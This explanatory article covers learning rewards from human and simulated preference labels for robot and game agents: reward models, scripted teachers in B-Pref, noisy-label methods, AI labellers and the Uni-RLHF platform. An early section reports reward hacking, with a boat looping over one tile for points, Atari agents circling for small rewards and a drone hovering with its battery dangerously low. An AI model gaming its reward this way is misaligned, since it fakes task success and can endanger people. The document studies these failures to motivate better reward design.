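# Crowdsourced human feedback for reinforcement learning: annotation platforms, label quality and the problem of comparing methods

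## How agents learn from human judgements, and why results are hard to compare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the screen of a video game), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

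In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch an agent and judge its behaviour, and a model fitted to their judgements supplies the reward. These people are often crowd workers, who are paid annotators without training in the field. The technique is best known for tuning language models, but researchers developed its present form on simulated robots and video games, where they can check the outcome against a score.

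### Why not write the reward by hand?

Developers usually write an environment's reward function in code. A line or two may be enough for a running robot, but driving takes more. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for a simulated car that took a good deal of adjustment and ended up with eight terms. The car gains points equal to the distance it travels, 20 points for reaching its goal and 0.3 for keeping to the lane that leads there. It loses 40 for a collision, 6 for a mistake such as leaving the road, 1 for each change of lane and 0.3 for every time step. The eighth term applies if the car ends within 20 metres of the goal, and gives it the smaller of 10 points and one fifth of the remaining distance. Read literally, that gives 4 points for stopping 20 metres short and only 1 for stopping 5 metres short. This may be a misprint, but mistakes like it are easy to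 make in a reward formula and hard to notice afterwards.

Reward weights, such as a penalty of 40 rather than 30 for a collision, are not derived from any principle. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on learned driving and found out how the reward was designed for eight of them. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a formula and then changed its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full.

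Agents also exploit flaws in the rewards that designers write. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a boat race in which the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers want the boat to complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping back and forth over one tile, and nothing in the reward rules this out. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. It also occurs in less artificial settings. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions Atari games in which agents circle through a loop that repeatedly gives a small reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues attribute the problem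 to designers' limited foresight, since designers test a reward against the situations they have in mind and the agent later meets others.

Some of these failures come from the environment rather than the reward, as when an agent finds a bug in a simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Flawed rewards, more than flawed environments, call for a different way to specify what an agent should do. Human judgement is an obvious candidate, because someone who can't write a formula for a good backflip, or control a one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate one, can still tell which of two attempts came closer.

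### From one comparison to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that later work mostly follows. Their system runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy against the current estimate of the reward. The system also cuts pairs of segments from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. It keeps refitting a neural network, the reward model, to the person's answers.

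A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions that the annotator sees as video; here it lasted one to two seconds. A query shows two segments side by side, and the annotator judges in which one better things happen. The annotator could choose either segment, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system gave full weight to a chosen segment, gave half to each in a tie, and discarded "can't tell" answers. Annotators typically answered a query in three to five seconds.

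The reward model has to give a number to every single step, yet no annotator has ever stated a number. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, and a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The model then puts the probability that the annotator prefers the first segment at

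$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model's step-by-step predictions sum to 3 for one clip of a hopping robot and 2 for another, the predicted probability P that the annotator chooses the first clip is e³ / (e³ + e²). This is about 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73.

Next comes the answer, and with it the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the prediction did:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P + \mu_2 \ln(1-P)\right]$$

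Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the recorded weights: 1 and 0 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and one half each for a tie. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first clip, 1.31 for the second and 0.81 for a tie. Training changes the network to lower the loss. If the annotator picks the first clip, as expected, the gap between the two sums widens a little. If the annotator picks the second, the gap shrinks, and the adjustment is 2.7 times as strong. Over hundreds of queries, the network comes to predict high rewards for the kinds of step that appear repeatedly in preferred clips, and the agent learns to produce more of them.

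The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73 as 3 and 2. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant. The constant does not matter when all episodes are the same length. But if an episode ends when the robot falls over, a reward that happens to be positive at every step encourages the robot to stay on its feet, whatever the annotators thought. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and spread. They also removed such endings from their tasks, because an ending reveals something about the goal that nobody has told the agent.

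The plain formula also penalizes human error heavily. If the sums are 12 and 2, it gives a vote for the second clip almost no probability, so a single mistaken vote produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the example's probability only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it limits the loss from the mistaken vote to about 3.

The recipe is still in use nine years later. *PrefO2O* (2026) fits its reward model with the same formula and loss. So does one version of the method in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which gets its answers from a vision-language model instead of a person.

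### Learning online and learning from a file

In the 2017 experiments the agents learned online, adjusting their behaviour as they acted and received rewards, and new queries kept coming from their latest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead asked all the queries at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

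Online learning makes it hard to compare methods, though, because the clips annotators see depend on what the agent did. A second team with a different algorithm gets different clips and needs new people to judge them.

Offline reinforcement learning removes this dependence. The agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. Annotators compare segments from the dataset, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the result. Any number of methods can then use the same set of answers. However, the agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

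The files usually come from *D4RL*, a collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assembled for offline learning in general, without human feedback in mind. Yuan and colleagues added human labels to three of its domains, in which an agent faces quite different tasks.

In the locomotion tasks Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah, the robot should run or hop forward as fast as it can. Each task has several datasets. "Medium" holds a million steps from a policy whose training stopped partway. "Medium-replay" holds all the steps the agent recorded while training to that level, only about 100,000 for HalfCheetah. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert behaviour in equal parts.

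In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a point in a maze, and the hand-designed reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Most of the recordings show the robot walking to other places, so the agent has to join parts of different recordings into a route that may not appear in any of them.

Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Its "human" files contain 25 demonstrations per task. The "expert" files come from a trained policy, and the "cloned" files are half demonstrations and half output from a policy that imitates them.

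To put such different tasks on one scale, Fu and colleagues defined a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

The return is the total reward of an episode, averaged over many episodes. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns on HalfCheetah of −280 for a random policy and 12,135 for the expert. In the original D4RL tests, an offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), reached 5,232 after training on the medium file. That is 5,512 above the random policy, or 44% of the 12,415 gap between random and expert, so CQL's score is 44.

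A score of 44 means different things in different domains. The locomotion "expert" is an agent trained online with a standard algorithm. For AntMaze, Fu and colleagues used an estimate of the highest possible score, so a 44 there means that the ant reached its goal in 44% of attempts. The Adroit expert is a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then trained further. Agents can outscore it: simple imitation of the expert hammering dataset scored 125.6. An average over the three domains therefore combines different kinds of quantities. The return always comes from the hand-designed reward, even when the agent learned from human answers without access to that reward. An agent that does what its annotators wanted therefore loses points wherever their wishes differ from the hand-designed reward.

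### What can differ between two studies

Two papers can each report a normalised score for learning from comparisons on the same dataset and still have used different set-ups. They can differ, among other things, in who answered the queries and what those people had been told; in the length of the segments, the number of queries, how the queries were chosen and whether ties were allowed; and in the reward model, the policy algorithm and the number of repeated runs. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions relating to the person, the interface or the model. They also count the annotator's knowledge and tiredness as part of the state in which an answer is given.

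Studies differ widely on these points. Some use a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by comparing the total hand-designed reward of the two segments. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used several variants of such a teacher, as did *PB²* (2025), which tests a method for learning from very few queries.

| Study | Who answers | Queries per task | Near ties | Runs per result |
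|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors; an author on two robot tasks | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari | "Tie" or "can't tell" | 1 with human answers, 3 or 5 with a scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues | Scripted teachers | Several budgets | One variant records half each | 10 |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 crowd workers | 2,000 for Atari | Half each | 3 |
| *PB²* | Scripted teacher | 4 to 20 for navigation | Random answer | 5 or 10 |

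There is at least some evidence that most of these choices change scores. In a study by Christiano and colleagues, the contractors who judged a four-legged robot were told to prefer robots that stood upright, and to consider speed only after that. The resulting agent did markedly better than agents trained on a scripted teacher's answers, and the researchers credited the instruction. This was a single run, but if their explanation is right, one sentence of instructions produced a gain that a reader could easily have mistaken for a general advantage of human feedback.

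Matching the number of queries is a poor way to make two studies comparable, because some queries are more informative than others. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. They had three reward models predict the annotator's answer for each pair of clips, then showed the annotator the pairs on which the predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studied rewards for single states rather than comparisons. In two small test domains, it trained policies on every possible choice of states to label. For the same labelling budget, the policy's performance depended strongly on which states were labelled.

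The two studies with scripted teachers treat ties differently. When two segments earn nearly the same reward, the "Equal" teacher of Lee and colleagues records half for each. *PB²* states that it follows this teacher, but it gives such pairs a random preference. The two rules should have much the same effect on average over thousands of queries, but with only 4 to 20, a couple of random labels could skew the reward model. The studies also use different scales. Lee and colleagues also report normalised returns, but they divide by the return an agent achieves when it trains on the hand-designed reward, so their numbers are not D4RL scores.

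The largest differences in score come from parts of the system that have nothing to do with annotators. Yuan and colleagues trained different policy algorithms on one set of crowd labels for the medium Walker2d file. With a plain network as the reward model, implicit Q-learning (IQL) scored 78.4 and TD3BC scored 26.3. Switching to a transformer, which judges each step using the steps before it, raised IQL's score by one point, to 79.4, and TD3BC's by about 58, to 84.1. These are averages of only three runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

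Chance alone can produce large differences in results. Every run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and different seeds give different agents. Yuan and colleagues trained three agents on the Atari game Breakout using the hand-designed reward and no labels. The agents' scores averaged 79.9, with a standard deviation of 42.0.

Suppose Team A reports a score of 74 on medium Walker2d using a new rule for choosing queries, and Team B had earlier reported 62 using queries chosen at random. Team A's members answered 1,000 queries themselves, put upright posture first, allowed ties, and trained with IQL on five seeds. Team B paid crowd workers for 500 answers, told them only that faster is better, did not allow ties, and trained with TD3BC on three seeds. The new rule might account for the whole 12-point difference. It might also have had no effect, or have lowered the score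 by 3 points while the extra queries and the steadier policy algorithm raised it by 15. Readers can't work out the separate effects of at least half a dozen factors from one difference in scores, and, judging by the Walker2d figures, those effects may not even be additive.

Team A can make a better comparison by running random choice in its own set-up with everything else held fixed, and a careful team will do so. This shows which method works better with Team A's annotators, instructions and algorithms. The result is of little help to a third team testing another rule, because that team has no access to Team A's annotators and must start again with its own.

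Researchers have proposed two ways to make results easier to compare. Lee and colleagues replace human annotators with scripted teachers, which anyone can run as often as they like. Some of these teachers make deliberate errors so that they behave more like people. Yuan and colleagues keep human annotators and share their annotation platform, the crowd workers' answers, and reference implementations for training on those answers.

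## The case for simulated annotators

The first argument for replacing human annotators with a program is the number of labels that a fair comparison of methods needs. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared five learning methods on six simulated robot tasks at five rates of labelling error, with ten runs of every combination. The label budgets add up to about 19 million labels. At four seconds each, a typical time for the annotators in Christiano and colleagues' study, these would take one person about 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. A program can compute them almost instantly. When Cheng and colleagues tried their method with real people, they used five students, one task and a budget of 100 labels.

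The agents in these experiments learn online, so each time researchers change a setting, someone has to judge new clips while training is paused. With a program judging the clips instead, Lee and colleagues could run all the experiments for their benchmark, B-Pref, on a single consumer graphics card.

Studies with human annotators are hard to repeat, even with unlimited money, because annotators may change their minds about what a good walk looks like. A scripted teacher with published settings follows the same rule wherever it is used.

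A simulated annotator also lets researchers measure an agent's performance exactly. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can compute how much of a person's reward function an agent has learned, because nobody has access to that function. A scripted teacher's answers come from a hand-designed reward, so the agent's return under that reward is the right test of whether it learned what the teacher was rewarding.

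Earlier studies with simulated annotators, including that of Christiano and colleagues, used a perfect teacher, which always chooses the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic. They kept the perfect teacher for reference and added five designed to make mistakes.

### How the B-Pref teachers answer

B-Pref has four tasks: a two-legged robot walking, a four-legged robot walking, a robot arm pressing a button, and a robot arm sweeping a puck into a hole. The agent receives measurements such as joint positions instead of images, and the hand-designed reward is dense, so it gives useful guidance at most steps. Lee and colleagues avoided images and rare rewards because the difficulties they add would make feedback methods harder to compare. Each query shows two clips, each 50 steps long for the walking robots and 25 for the arm.

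The teacher goes through up to four steps to answer a query. It first discards the query if both clips have a total reward below a threshold, much as a person might refuse to choose between two failures. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, it records a tie. Otherwise it chooses the first clip with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

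and finally it reverses its choice with probability ε. Here r_t is the hand-designed reward at step t, and H is the number of steps in the clip. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with known rewards in place of predicted ones.

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher chooses the better clip. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always chooses the clip with the higher G. The discount factor γ models a memory that favours the end of the clip. All steps count equally at γ = 1, while at γ = 0.9 the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the total weight.

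The perfect teacher might compare two clips of a walking robot, shortened here to five steps each. In clip A, the robot starts well and then stumbles, earning 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 3.2. In clip B, it recovers from a bad start and earns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, a total of 2.9. The teacher chooses A because its total is higher.

The stochastic teacher has β = 1. The totals differ by 0.3, so it chooses A with probability e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^2.9), or 0.57, and gets this query wrong 43% of the time.

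The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9 and no randomness. It multiplies the five rewards by 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Clip A now totals 2.46 and clip B totals 2.53, so it chooses B every time.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No errors | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 0.57 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Mistaken | Reverses one answer in ten | A with probability 0.9 |
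| Tie-giving | Records near-equal totals as a tie | Tie or A, depending on the agent's current skill |
| Skipping | Discards pairs of poor clips | A |

The tie-giving and skipping teachers use thresholds that rise with the agent's skill, which seems a fair imitation of people. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. If the agent averages 0.7 per step, the threshold for a five-step clip is 0.35, and the difference of 0.3 counts as a tie. If it averages only 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 and the teacher chooses A.

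A less obvious weakness of the stochastic teacher is that its error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the totals in the example would differ by 3 instead of 0.3, and the same teacher would choose A with probability 0.95. Setting β to 1 on every task therefore does not give every task the same error rate.

Each flawed teacher has only one kind of flaw, so researchers can study each flaw's effect separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real human behaviour may not match any single flaw, and note that other researchers can combine the flaws.

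### How learning methods held up under error

The benchmark compares PrefPPO, the 2017 system with a newer policy algorithm, and PEBBLE, a method from earlier in 2021 that makes better use of each label. Before the first query, PEBBLE's agent explores, earning an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience so the agent can keep learning from it. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase to make the comparison fair.

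B-Pref scored the walking agents by normalised return, on its own scale, and the robot arm by its success rate. It reported the interquartile mean of ten runs, which averages the middle half so that one unusual run doesn't decide the result. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, with its largest lead on the arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from simulated teachers that were perfect, gave ties or skipped queries, but often did badly with those that made mistakes or chose stochastically.

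Cheng and colleagues later published exact figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The table gives returns for the walking robots and percentage success rates for the arm. Most entries average five runs. For the last row, the researchers also provided two to four times as many labels.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
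| Tie-giving | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| 10% of answers reversed | 749 | – | 93 | – |
| 30% of answers reversed | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

With 10% of labels wrong, PEBBLE lost about 15% of its return on Walker and 7 points on Button Press. These losses are milder than later papers often suggest when they cite B-Pref for the claim that this error rate badly damages learning. With 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE's performance collapsed despite the extra labels.

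The short-sighted teacher did much less harm, although its errors are systematic. This is probably because good steps appear near the start of some clips and near the end of others, so over many queries the reward model can still learn which steps are good.

On the harder tasks, the perfect teacher did not produce the best results. On Quadruped, PEBBLE reached 620 with the perfect teacher and 776 with the one that skips queries. Five runs are too few to establish this difference because the results varied so much (the perfect teacher's had a standard deviation of 194), but Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern on Quadruped in their own ten runs. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference as a full preference. A person who can answer "equal" may give more useful labels than an error-free program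 that must always choose.

B-Pref also let Lee and colleagues test rules for choosing queries. One rule picks pairs on which several reward models disagree, as in the 2017 system, and another picks pairs on which a single model is least certain. A third, coverage, picks pairs that differ from one another as much as possible. On Quadruped, the two rules based on uncertainty gave the best results, while coverage was slower to compute and no better than random choice. The uncertain pairs drew more ties than random pairs from the teacher that can give ties, but the agents still earned higher returns. Disagreement had more mixed results in 2017, and one more task doesn't settle the question, but the difference here can't be attributed to the annotators.

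Concentrating queries early or late in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly. Label smoothing replaces label weights of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, much like the 2017 assumption that one answer in ten is random. It helped only marginally with the mistaken teacher. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result at 30% error, where PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker with smoothing and 431 without it.

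### Errors as an experimental control

Cheng and colleagues used a simulated annotator to develop a method that resists bad labels. They could program the annotator to be wrong on exactly 30% of queries, which nobody could instruct a group of people to do. The method trains the reward model on answers that the model already predicts with reasonable probability and ignores doubtful ones. If an answer's predicted probability is below one in a thousand, the method treats it as a mistake and reverses the label.

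With 10,000 labels on Button Press, this method succeeded in 99.9% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, 92% when 20% were wrong and 39% when 30% were wrong. With 20,000 labels, its success rate at 30% wrong labels rose to 80%, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. Practitioners could use these results to estimate how many extra labels they need to make up for wrong ones.

Simulated errors also show whether such a filter finds the labels that are wrong. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the 60% of labels that best fit its predictions and passes them to the next model for training, so no model relies only on its own selection. When the researchers reversed 40% of the labels for a task in which a robot arm hammers a nail, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Computing that figure requires the correct answer to every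 query. On Button Press at the same error rate, PEBBLE failed completely. The selection alone raised success to around 40%, and adding a single expert demonstration raised it to around 90%.

Researchers have also used scripted teachers to study questions that B-Pref did not cover. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how a company could serve customers with different tastes without training a separate policy for each. Their example is medical exoskeletons, because having to validate a new policy for every customer would be very expensive. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy per group.

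The 30 users in their experiments are programs. For the Hopper and Walker2d robots, each user weights energy efficiency, steady posture and a regular gait differently. It labels one 50-step segment at a time, good if the weighted score exceeds 0.5 and bad otherwise. Suppose a segment scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 on the three qualities. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives it 0.53 and labels it good, while one with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives it 0.47 and labels it bad.

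To make simulated users more lifelike, Kim and colleagues adapted B-Pref's five kinds of error to single segments and applied one at random to each label. A milder setting altered 16% of the labels, and a harsher one altered 28%. Some of the errors removed a label or turned it into a half-and-half answer, so fewer than 28% of answers were reversed even in the harsher setting. PREC's advantage over the alternatives largely persisted at both levels.

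The problem of units is more serious here, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and so no segment can be more than 0.5 from the threshold. With β = 1, the stochastic error therefore makes at least 38% of the labels it applies to wrong, even for segments with the highest or lowest possible score. It applies to one label in five, so it accounts for around half of the 16%. The simulated users' mistakes are thus more like occasional random guesses than errors on close calls.

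Kim and colleagues say they used simulated users because five earlier studies, published between 2022 and 2025, had evaluated their methods this way, and because it let them test PREC on many different distributions of taste. Simulation also let them check whether PREC had grouped similar users together, since they could compare its groups with the users' true weights, which nobody would know for real customers. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, PREC scored 0.54 with five groups and the best rival scored 0.27. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

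### AI labellers

A newer kind of simulated annotator uses an AI labeller instead of a reward formula. The labeller receives a sentence stating the goal and two examples of the agent's behaviour, and judges which example comes closer to the goal.

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) gets its labels from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The first prompt shows the model two images from the agent's environment and asks it to describe them and compare how well each achieves the goal. The second prompt gives the model its own analysis and asks it to turn this into a label. In the version for offline learning, *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), the model can answer that the first image is better, that the second is better, or that there is no discernible difference. The system discards the "no difference" answers and fits a reward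 model to the rest with the usual formula. Because the vision-language model compares single images, it can judge how far a drawer is open but has little evidence of how smoothly the arm moved.

Some AI labellers work from text rather than images. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) train an agent to control a traffic light using the judgements of a small language model. A template turns the simulator's readings into sentences about queues, the number of cars that passed and the grams of carbon they emitted. The model assesses two segments on every objective, compares them, and outputs 1 or 2 to indicate the better one, or 0 if it is unsure. Each round of labelling covers 1,024 pairs, which would take a person over an hour at four seconds each. The user can change the balance between traffic flow and emissions by rewriting one sentence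 of the prompt. The resulting agent outperformed agents trained for a single objective, but it did not outperform every baseline.

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a specialized labeller instead of prompting a general one. The researchers start from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and teach it to score how well a video of a robot arm matches an instruction. They need no human labels because they can rank the videos by how they made them. Videos of a program completing the task rank highest, videos of the same program stopped halfway rank in the middle, and videos of random movement rank lowest. The labeller also learns to score a video of the right task above a video of a different one. The researchers trained it on 45 tasks in one simulator and then used it to label five other tasks.

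Liu and colleagues gave three learning methods 100 labels per task, either from a scripted teacher or from VLP. With VLP's labels instead of the teacher's, average success rose from 62.9% to 71.0% for the method that fits a reward model and then trains with IQL. It rose from 55.2% to 57.5% and from 78.0% to 83.8% for the two methods that don't use a separate reward model. The two sources agreed on 97.4% of labels.

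It is surprising that a labeller that imitates the hand-designed reward this closely can beat it. On two of the five tasks the labels agreed completely and the scores were identical, so the whole gain comes from the other three. On Button Press the agreement rate was 93%, but the first method's success rate rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. If that agreement rate holds for the training labels, about seven labels in 100 caused the rise. Liu and colleagues suspect that the hand-designed reward on these three tasks does not quite capture the goal. That is possible, since success is measured separately from the reward. But on Drawer Close the VLP labels raised one method's score by 16 points and lowered another's by one, and with so few labels, changing a handful could raise or lower a score.

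General-purpose models have done worse as labellers. Huang and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to compare rendered images of segments from a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. Its answers contradicted the hand-designed reward on 36.4% of queries, and the RL-VLM-F method succeeded in only about 20% of attempts. With their own selection method and demonstrations, success reached about 90%. On two other tasks the error rate reached up to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and their method also performed poorly. They note that RL-VLM-F's published results came from an environment with a fixed starting position, while they varied the position of the arm and the goal. Gemini-1.5-Flash dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

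Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measure a label's accuracy against the hand-designed reward. A labeller can score 97% on that test and still disagree with people wherever the reward doesn't match their judgments. AI labellers also lack some of the scripted teacher's advantages as a benchmark. Researchers can't set their error rate, and if a provider changes or withdraws a commercial model, nobody can reproduce its earlier answers.

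### Does a scripted teacher defeat the purpose?

A scripted teacher needs a hand-designed reward to answer queries, and human feedback was meant to remove the need for one. Using a scripted teacher to train a robot for actual use makes no sense, because anyone who has the reward can train on it directly. Cheng and colleagues treat an agent trained directly on the reward as the upper limit for every other method.

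A benchmark uses a known reward to check a learning method, just as someone testing a kitchen scale uses a known weight. The method receives only answers to queries, as it would with a human annotator, and has to infer the goal from them without access to the hand-designed reward. If it can recover a goal that the researchers know, they have some reason to expect that it can recover one they don't. The known goal need not be the environment's own reward. Kim and colleagues, for example, made up 30 different tastes.

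I think this reply succeeds against the objection as stated.

Researchers can justifiably use scripted teachers to compare how much different methods learn from the same answers. To expect the same ranking with human annotators, they must also assume that human errors resemble the simulated ones. B-Pref's mistaken teacher reverses answers at random, regardless of what the clips show, whereas people may misjudge the same kind of clip in the same direction, or want something that the reward leaves out. The comparison also needs tasks on which bad labels lead to bad scores, which researchers can check by training an agent on a constant reward.

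Cheng and colleagues themselves call for error models that are closer to human behaviour. Their small test with people partly supports both sides. Five students with no background in robotics judged a one-legged robot's attempts at a backflip. Their answers differed from a scripted teacher's on nearly 40% of queries, four times the rate of B-Pref's mistaken teacher. Yet the method that had coped best with simulated errors also learned much better than PEBBLE from the students' labels, and its agent performed several backflips in a row.

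## The case for a shared platform and real human labels

If people and a scripted teacher can disagree as often as they did in the backflip test, a method that works well with scripted answers may work badly with human ones. Yuan and colleagues think researchers should test methods on answers from the kind of people who will use them. In their view, a scripted teacher imitates an unbiased expert with unlimited time, and few real projects have access to one. Many rely on crowd workers, who can be confused, inconsistent or even hostile.

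Researchers who prefer simulation also need human data, because they have to choose how often their scripted teachers make mistakes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, point out that most studies assume a value for the rationality constant β. They would like experiments with people to measure it for different tasks, kinds of feedback and stages of training. Without such measurements, it is hard to say whether B-Pref's stochastic teacher, with β = 1, makes more or fewer mistakes than a person.

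A computed score can also rank agents differently from the people who interact with them. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people played the cooking game Overcooked with artificial partners. One agent completed more episodes with its human partners than a rival did, but participants rated the rival higher and found it more adaptive and more human-like. In the game records, the rival bumped into people less often. Because participants rated finished agents and did not train them, the experiment supports testing agents with people more than it supports training them on human labels.

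Human labels are expensive, so Yuan and colleagues propose collecting them once and publishing them. Their label sets cover 30 tasks according to the 2024 paper and 32 according to the project site. The conference slides give the total as 15 million annotations, but this is the number of steps in the clips. Most tasks have 2,000 answers, so the number of human judgements is closer to 60,000. At ten seconds each, these would take about 170 hours. One team could manage that once, but it would be much harder for every team to repeat the work for each experiment.

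Yuan and colleagues also saw a shortage of tools, so they built the Uni-RLHF annotation platform. Other researchers had published annotation software, but most of it suited one kind of feedback and a handful of annotators.

### How Uni-RLHF works

Uni-RLHF's platform is a web application. Annotators work in their browsers, and a server stores the recorded behaviour and their answers, so many people can label at the same time.

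The environment interface connects the platform to a source of behaviour. To add an offline dataset, a researcher writes three functions: `load_datasets` reads the recordings, `sample` takes segments from them, and `visualize` turns a segment into something an annotator can watch. The rest of the platform stays the same. The platform already supports D4RL's robot tasks, 26 Atari games, three driving scenarios, and a few image-based control tasks and grid worlds.

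The query sampler selects the segments people see. It can sample at random or pick pairs on which several reward models disagree, as in the 2017 system. For online learning, it can favour the agent's recent behaviour, because an agent that has learned to walk gains little from judgements of its earlier falls. Researchers can also supply their own sampling rule.

The annotator then sees the clips, a description of the task, and controls that suit the kind of feedback, such as buttons for choosing a clip or a tool for drawing boxes on an image. A component called the feedback translator converts the response into a fixed format, matches it with its query and saves it in shared storage, such as a database.

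For online learning, Uni-RLHF's sampler copies pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience to a waiting list. Annotators label the pairs while the agent continues to train on the current reward model. When enough new labels have arrived, the system retrains the reward model and recalculates the rewards of the stored experience.

Yuan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, which they say assumed that training and labelling take turns. They cite Christiano and colleagues, among others, but Christiano's system already ran both at once. The advance is mainly that other researchers can now use a ready-made version.

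Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the online mode by teaching a simulated two-legged robot to do repeated front flips, a skill that is hard to capture in a reward formula. The robot first explored for 20,000 steps, as in PEBBLE. The sampler then added 20 random pairs to the waiting list every 10,000 steps, and the system retrained the reward model after every 50 answers. The run used 200 answers, so the reward model was retrained only four times. They report that the robot mastered the flips, and they show pictures and videos of it. The demonstration shows that asynchronous labelling can work, but not that it saves time, because they give no success rate and no comparison with a system that alternates between labelling and training.

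### One clip, five kinds of feedback

Uni-RLHF has a storage format for each of five kinds of feedback. Two invented driving clips illustrate how they differ. In clip A, which lasts 50 steps (five seconds), a car has to turn left at a crossing. It brakes behind a stopped car at step 12, starts turning at step 30 and enters the correct lane at step 46. In clip B, a car takes the same crossing faster and hits the stopped car.

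| Feedback | What the annotator does | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Chooses the better clip, or "equal" | A, B, (1, 0) |
| Attribute | Chooses, for each listed quality, the clip that shows more of it | A, B, speed (0, 1), caution (1, 0) |
| Evaluative | Rates one clip as bad, average or good | A, 2 |
| Visual | Marks the objects that matter | A, corner coordinates of a box around the stopped car |
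| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments | A, steps 12, 30 and 46 |

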